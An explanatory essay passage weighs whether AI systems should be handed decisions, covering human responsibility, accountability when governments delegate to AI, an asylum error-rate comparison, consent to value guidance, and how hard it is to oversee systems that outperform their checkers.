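Some people think an AI system should not take over certain decisions, even if it judged better than any human. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that granting AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise. He also thought some tasks, such as a judge's, should stay with humans whatever computers became able to do.

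Chang, who wants to build wisdom into machines, agrees that his layer cannot replace human moral agency. An AI system that recommends a disastrous war cannot lose an election or stand trial. If the president can say that she only followed its recommendation, nobody answers for the war. Delegating to AI may also encourage dishonesty. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal and leave the details to it.

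Requiring humans to make decisions can also do harm. Suppose officials wrongly reject 10% of valid asylum claims and an AI system would reject only 2%. Out of 10,000 people with valid claims, the officials would turn away 1,000 and the AI system 200. It would be hard to tell the 800 additional people turned away that officials had to decide their cases for the sake of human responsibility.

A government can avoid some of this conflict by delegating decisions while keeping responsibility for them. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions their officials make. A minister could let the AI system decide ordinary claims and still answer for choosing it, checking its mistakes, hearing appeals and switching it off if necessary. This could satisfy Leo's demand for human oversight, provided the oversight was real, but it would not satisfy Weizenbaum.

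Decisions about values need a different kind of consent. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that people have authorised from guidance that experts impose on them. Somebody who wants to stop gambling may ask an AI assistant to discourage her, and she remains in charge because she chose the goal. If a company steers her away from gambling without being asked, it has taken over that choice, even if its advice is identical. A society could similarly authorise an AI adviser through elections and laws, but the minority who voted against it would have to live with its guidance too.

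A minister who is responsible for an AI system must know enough to notice when it goes wrong, and this gets harder as the system becomes better than the people checking it. Johnson and colleagues ask whether people who hand over this kind of judgement to AI would become less wise. If they did, ministers would be legally responsible for decisions they could no longer judge.
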